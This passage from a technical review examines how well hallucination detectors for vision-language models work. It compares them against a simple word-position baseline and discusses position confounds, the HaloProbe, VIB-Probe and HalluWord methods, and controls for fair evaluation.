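For a single token, NLL gives the same ranking as perplexity. The baseline uses only the word's position in the caption, not the image, the model or the word itself, and gives later words a higher hallucination score. A second version divides the position by the length of the caption. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, with means taken over all six VLMs.

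| Score | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 72.2 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 73.6 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| IC | 74.8 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| CL | 82.3 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 82.8 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| SVAR | 81.4 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| PAS | 83.4 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Position | 83.2 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Position divided by length | 84.6 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

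Position beat NLL for every VLM, by 7 to 13 points. On average, it came within two points of SVAR, the best internal detector. For both LLaVA models, the length-adjusted version of position beat all seven detectors. Plain position can give a warning while the model is still writing, but the length-adjusted version needs the finished caption.

Internal signals added more for some newer VLMs. The best detector beat length-adjusted position by 5 points for Qwen3-VL and by 7.5 for Gemma-4, but on MSCOCO with the still newer Qwen3.5-9B, position was again within 1.4 points of the best detector. Results also depended on the photographs. On Objects365, a second collection, length-adjusted position averaged only 66.5, compared with 71.4 for GLSim. For Qwen3-VL, position scored 57 there, not far above guessing, while SVAR scored 71.5, so SVAR must have used something besides position.

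### How much of a score comes from position

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of CL, GLSim, SVAR and PAS had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with a word's position in the caption. This doesn't prove that the scores depend on position, because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so even a perfect detector would give later words higher scores on average.

To separate the two explanations, the Princeton researchers edited the captions and recalculated the scores of objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. One edit removed every sentence before the one that mentioned the object, which moved the object to the front of the caption but also deleted its context. The other replaced those sentences with filler of about the same length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced, which deleted the context but left the object roughly where it was.

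A detector that used only position would give a lower score after the removal but not after the replacement. If removal lowers a score by 1 standard deviation and replacement lowers it by 0.33, position accounts for the remaining 67% of the drop. By this measure, position accounted for about 20% of the drop for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS.

This is unsurprising because PAS adds up attention over all the earlier words in the caption, and later words have more words before them. If a word spread its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image positions and the earlier caption words, the caption's share would be 2% for the 11th word and 15% for the 101st, whatever the picture showed. SVAR has the opposite problem, since a growing caption takes attention away from the image.

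IC didn't change in either test, because it uses only the image positions, which come before the caption. NLL moved the other way, rising after the removal, probably because a word is harder to predict without its context. The percentages are for LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the newer VLMs, the internal detectors depended less on position, though SVAR and PAS still showed the effect most consistently.

### A blank image and a reversed description

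The researchers also replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, keeping the caption and its labels. A detector that compares words with the picture should then do no better than guessing. NLL, entropy and IC fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim usually ended slightly above chance. But with both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before. SVAR measures how much attention goes to the image, but for these models the content of the image made little difference to how well it worked. With Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, SVAR did get worse.

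NLL therefore responds to the image even though it is a weaker detector. It falls behind mainly on hallucinated words that the VLM would still predict from the caption and a grey image. These words presumably come from the VLM's language prior, and on them every internal detector beat NLL and entropy by at least 0.12 in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. On the other hallucinations, NLL and entropy did about as well as the best internal detector. This fits perplexity's weak results on VizWiz.

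Position probably works because VLMs tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. To break this pattern, the researchers asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a blind user might plausibly do to learn about easily missed details. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, and position did no better than NLL and entropy. IC, CL and GLSim held up better. The effect was weaker in the newer VLMs.

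Under a milder prompt change, which asked for the most obvious objects first, position remained as strong a predictor as before. The LLaVA-1.5-7B row of that test is doubtful because every published figure, including the hallucination rate, matches the result under the original prompt to one decimal place. The paper interprets this as the model being insensitive to the wording, but a copying error could also explain it.

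### Adding detectors to position

If several detectors mostly measure position, combining them should add little. The researchers tested this by fitting logistic regressions, which are score ensembles with learned weights, on 5,000 training images. They started with position and added the detectors in groups. The table gives AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where guessing would score 0.23.

| Scores in the ensemble | AUPRC |
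|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + CL and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + IC | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position. Adding NLL and entropy, the two weakest detectors on their own, raised the score from 0.66 to 0.71, which supports the idea behind averaging perplexity with a probe. But the gain depends on the model. NLL and entropy helped less for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and nothing beyond CL and GLSim made much difference for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

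The full ensemble is far better than any single detector, but part of its advantage comes from training on labelled data. Its regression learned its weights from thousands of labelled MSCOCO captions, while the single detectors had at most a few settings to tune. The regression also uses position in the caption as an input, so it would probably lose accuracy on captions that start with the small objects.

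### Why attention to the image can mislead

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that the common claim that hallucinated objects receive less image attention than real ones relies on a misleading average. In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the claim was true on average, but at most positions in the caption, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

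This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, and hallucinations come late. Let $A$ be the attention a word gives to the image, $y$ whether its object is real or hallucinated, and $t$ its position. The overall average is

$$E[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, E[A \mid y, t]$$

Suppose real objects have an attention of 0.60 early in the caption and 0.30 late, while hallucinated ones have 0.62 and 0.32. If 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the hallucinated ones come early, the averages are 0.54 for real objects and 0.38 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated objects have slightly more attention at both positions, but their average is lower because most of them come late.

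Repetition is a second confounder. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. At the same position in a caption, a larger share of hallucinated mentions than of real ones are first mentions, so their average attention is higher. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects disappeared. Average attention to the image is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a particular word is hallucinated, though attention in individual layers and heads may still be informative.

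### Training on position and internal signals separately

Position and repetition do predict hallucinations, so discarding them would waste information. If a classifier receives them along with thousands of internal features, however, it may learn the easy ones and neglect the rest. HaloProbe splits the task between two models:

1. The prior $g$ is a one-layer network that receives only the word's position and the number of times the object has appeared. It learns from ordinary captions how often such a word is correct.
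2. The balanced model $f$ receives 4,102 inputs, mostly attention statistics from every head in every layer. Its training data repeats the rarer class until real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and repetition count. Position and repetition then can't predict the label on their own, so the model has to learn from the internal signals.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability $p$ that the object is real:

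$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{g}{1-g}$$

If the internal evidence gives $f = 0.7$, the combined probability is 0.95 for an early word with $g = 0.9$ and 0.7 for a late word with $g = 0.5$.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 and judged 90% of object mentions correctly. Accepting every mention would have been right about 84% of the time, because the published precision and recall imply that about 16% of mentions were hallucinated. They also imply that HaloProbe caught around 60% of the hallucinated mentions. If a system showed only the mentions HaloProbe accepted, coverage would be about 86% and risk would fall from about 16% to 7.5%.

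The comparison with earlier detectors is weaker than it looks. Zohrabi and colleagues copied the results for the four earlier detectors from other papers and argue that all the test images come from the same distribution. But three of the four were tested on 200 images that researchers had picked because they provoke hallucinations.

The paper also measures how much each part of HaloProbe contributes when its scores guide caption correction. Without correction, about 52% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object. The full method reduced this to 19.4%, averaged over three ways of correcting the captions. The figure rose to 22.0% without the detailed attention features, 25.8% with a single model trained on all the inputs together, and 36.1% without position and repetition.

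HaloProbe therefore still relies heavily on position, but it confines most of that reliance to a small separate model. If users began asking for small objects first, a developer could in principle refit the two-input prior on a modest set of new labelled captions and keep the larger model. This would work only if the internal signals kept the same meaning at each position. The captioning experiments don't test whether they would, because they use one prompt and one source of photographs.

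### A detector trained on one dataset and used on another

*VIB-Probe* (January 2026) addresses shortcuts by limiting how much information a probe can keep. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it takes the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads, about 131,000 numbers per token, and compresses them to 256 before making a prediction. The method comes from information bottleneck theory. During training, the encoder turns each input $\mathbf{v}$ into a probability distribution over compressed vectors $\mathbf{z}$, and the loss has two parts:

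$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{v}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The second part is a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from a fixed standard one, which contains no information about the input. Training therefore favours keeping a detail only if it improves the prediction. Removing the penalty lowered AUPRC from 82.4 to 71.9 on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions in which experts labelled each segment. A plain probe on hidden states scored close to that, at 69.8.

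The transfer test used detectors trained on POPE-Popular, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The plain probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, more than VIB-Probe's.

A decline of this kind combines the effect of changing the training data with differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Even when the plain probe was trained and tested on the same benchmark, it had an AUROC of about 95 on POPE but only 77 on M-HalDetect. If the 32.4% is measured from the probe's score on POPE, more than half of the fall would have happened without any change of training data. The linking-failure probe's fall to 64% accuracy on OKVQA and HARMONY's decline on mixed data are hard to interpret for the same reason.

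A second experiment kept the benchmark and altered the test images with rotation, blur and changes in brightness. The table gives AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Detector | POPE, original | POPE, altered | COCO captions, original | COCO captions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 77.4 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Plain probe | 94.7 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 63.2 |
| VIB-Probe | 96.5 | 88.8 | 75.2 | 73.8 |

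The plain probe lost 18 points on POPE because of defects common in real photographs. VIB-Probe lost 8, so compression made the detector more robust to poor images.

An information bottleneck offers less protection against a shortcut like position. Its penalty discourages the encoder from keeping details that don't help on the training data, but position does help there and takes very little information to store. The encoder could therefore keep position and discard more complicated visual evidence. HaloProbe's balanced training addresses this problem directly, but only for confounders that the developer has thought of.

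### A detector trained on one model and used on another

A probe trained on one VLM, the source, can't be applied directly to another VLM's hidden states. *HalluWord* (November 2026) tests a way around this with word-level labels on answers from six VLMs. A developer feeds the second VLM's answers to the source and records both models' hidden states for the same words. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, learns to convert the second model's states into the source's format so that the original probe can score them. This takes many answers from the second VLM but no hallucination labels for them.

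The table compares a probe transferred from LLaVA-1.5-7B with a similarly designed probe trained on each VLM's own labelled answers. Average precision, like AUPRC, is higher when the most suspect words are ranked correctly. All figures are percentages.

| VLM | AUROC, own | AUROC, transferred | Average precision, own | Average precision, transferred | F1, own | F1, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
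| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.4 | 90.7 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | 93.6 | 93.0 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 92.9 | 92.1 | 54.2 | 46.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 46.2 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |

The transferred probe's AUROC was almost as high as a newly trained probe's on all four VLMs, while NLL scored only 67 to 73. The transferred probe's F1, which depends on the threshold, was 2 to 12 points lower than the new probe's.

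GLM had the largest loss. The transferred probe kept the threshold that suited LLaVA, where 15.6% of the words are hallucinated, compared with only 6.4% for GLM. About 31% of the GLM words it flagged were hallucinations, compared with 49% for GLM's own probe. The threshold can't explain all of this drop, because average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell by 10 points. As with strict risk limits, AUROC did not reveal a loss of accuracy among the most extreme scores.

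Detectors trained on one VLM and tested on the other five had a mean F1 between 49 and 54, depending on the source VLM. Transfer looked much better on HalLoc-Instruct, where all six VLMs processed the same prepared answers and the mean F1 was about 85. Those answers contain inserted errors, which may be easier to find than errors a model makes itself.

Successful transfer doesn't show that a probe uses the image, because the conversion could also carry over information about the answer's wording or length. HalluWord has no baseline for position or length, and length is likely to matter because the answers average about ten words and some have only one. If a one-word answer is wrong, its only word is hallucinated, but a wrong ten-word answer may contain only one hallucinated word. A word in a short answer is therefore more likely to be hallucinated, and a detector could learn this without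 using the image.

A separate VLM that reads the image, question and answer avoids incompatible hidden states. HalluWord fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on answers from five of the VLMs. The resulting detector had an average F1 of 70.1 on those five and 64.5 on Qwen3.5-4B, whose labels were not used in its training. GPT-6.1-sol scored 65.8 on Qwen3.5-4B without fine-tuning, but it was one of the two models that had labelled the words, which probably raised its score.

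### Controls for a fair comparison

The first control is a position or length baseline. For descriptions, the Princeton researchers recommend the position of a word's first token, which requires no extra computation. For short answers, where position hardly varies, the number of tokens in the answer can be used instead. A trained detector also needs a trained baseline, such as a small classifier that receives only position, length and repetition. Otherwise the detector gets credit for what it learned about the dataset from the labels. A blank-image test can then show whether the detector responds to the picture.

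The second is a question-only baseline, a classifier that predicts from the question text alone whether the VLM will answer wrongly. None of the four papers includes one. The selector that Whitehead and colleagues trained on the question alone did well at 20% risk but was useless at 1%, so the developer has to compare the baseline with the detector at the product's own risk limit.

The third is a dataset that played no part in training the detector or choosing its layer and threshold. A low score on that dataset could mean poor transfer or harder questions, so the evaluator also needs the scores of perplexity and of a second detector trained on the new dataset. If the second detector does much better than the transferred one, the problem is transfer, and labelled examples from the new dataset should help. If both do badly, the errors are hard to detect with that kind of signal. If perplexity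 beats the transferred detector, the developer is better off using perplexity until new labels are available.
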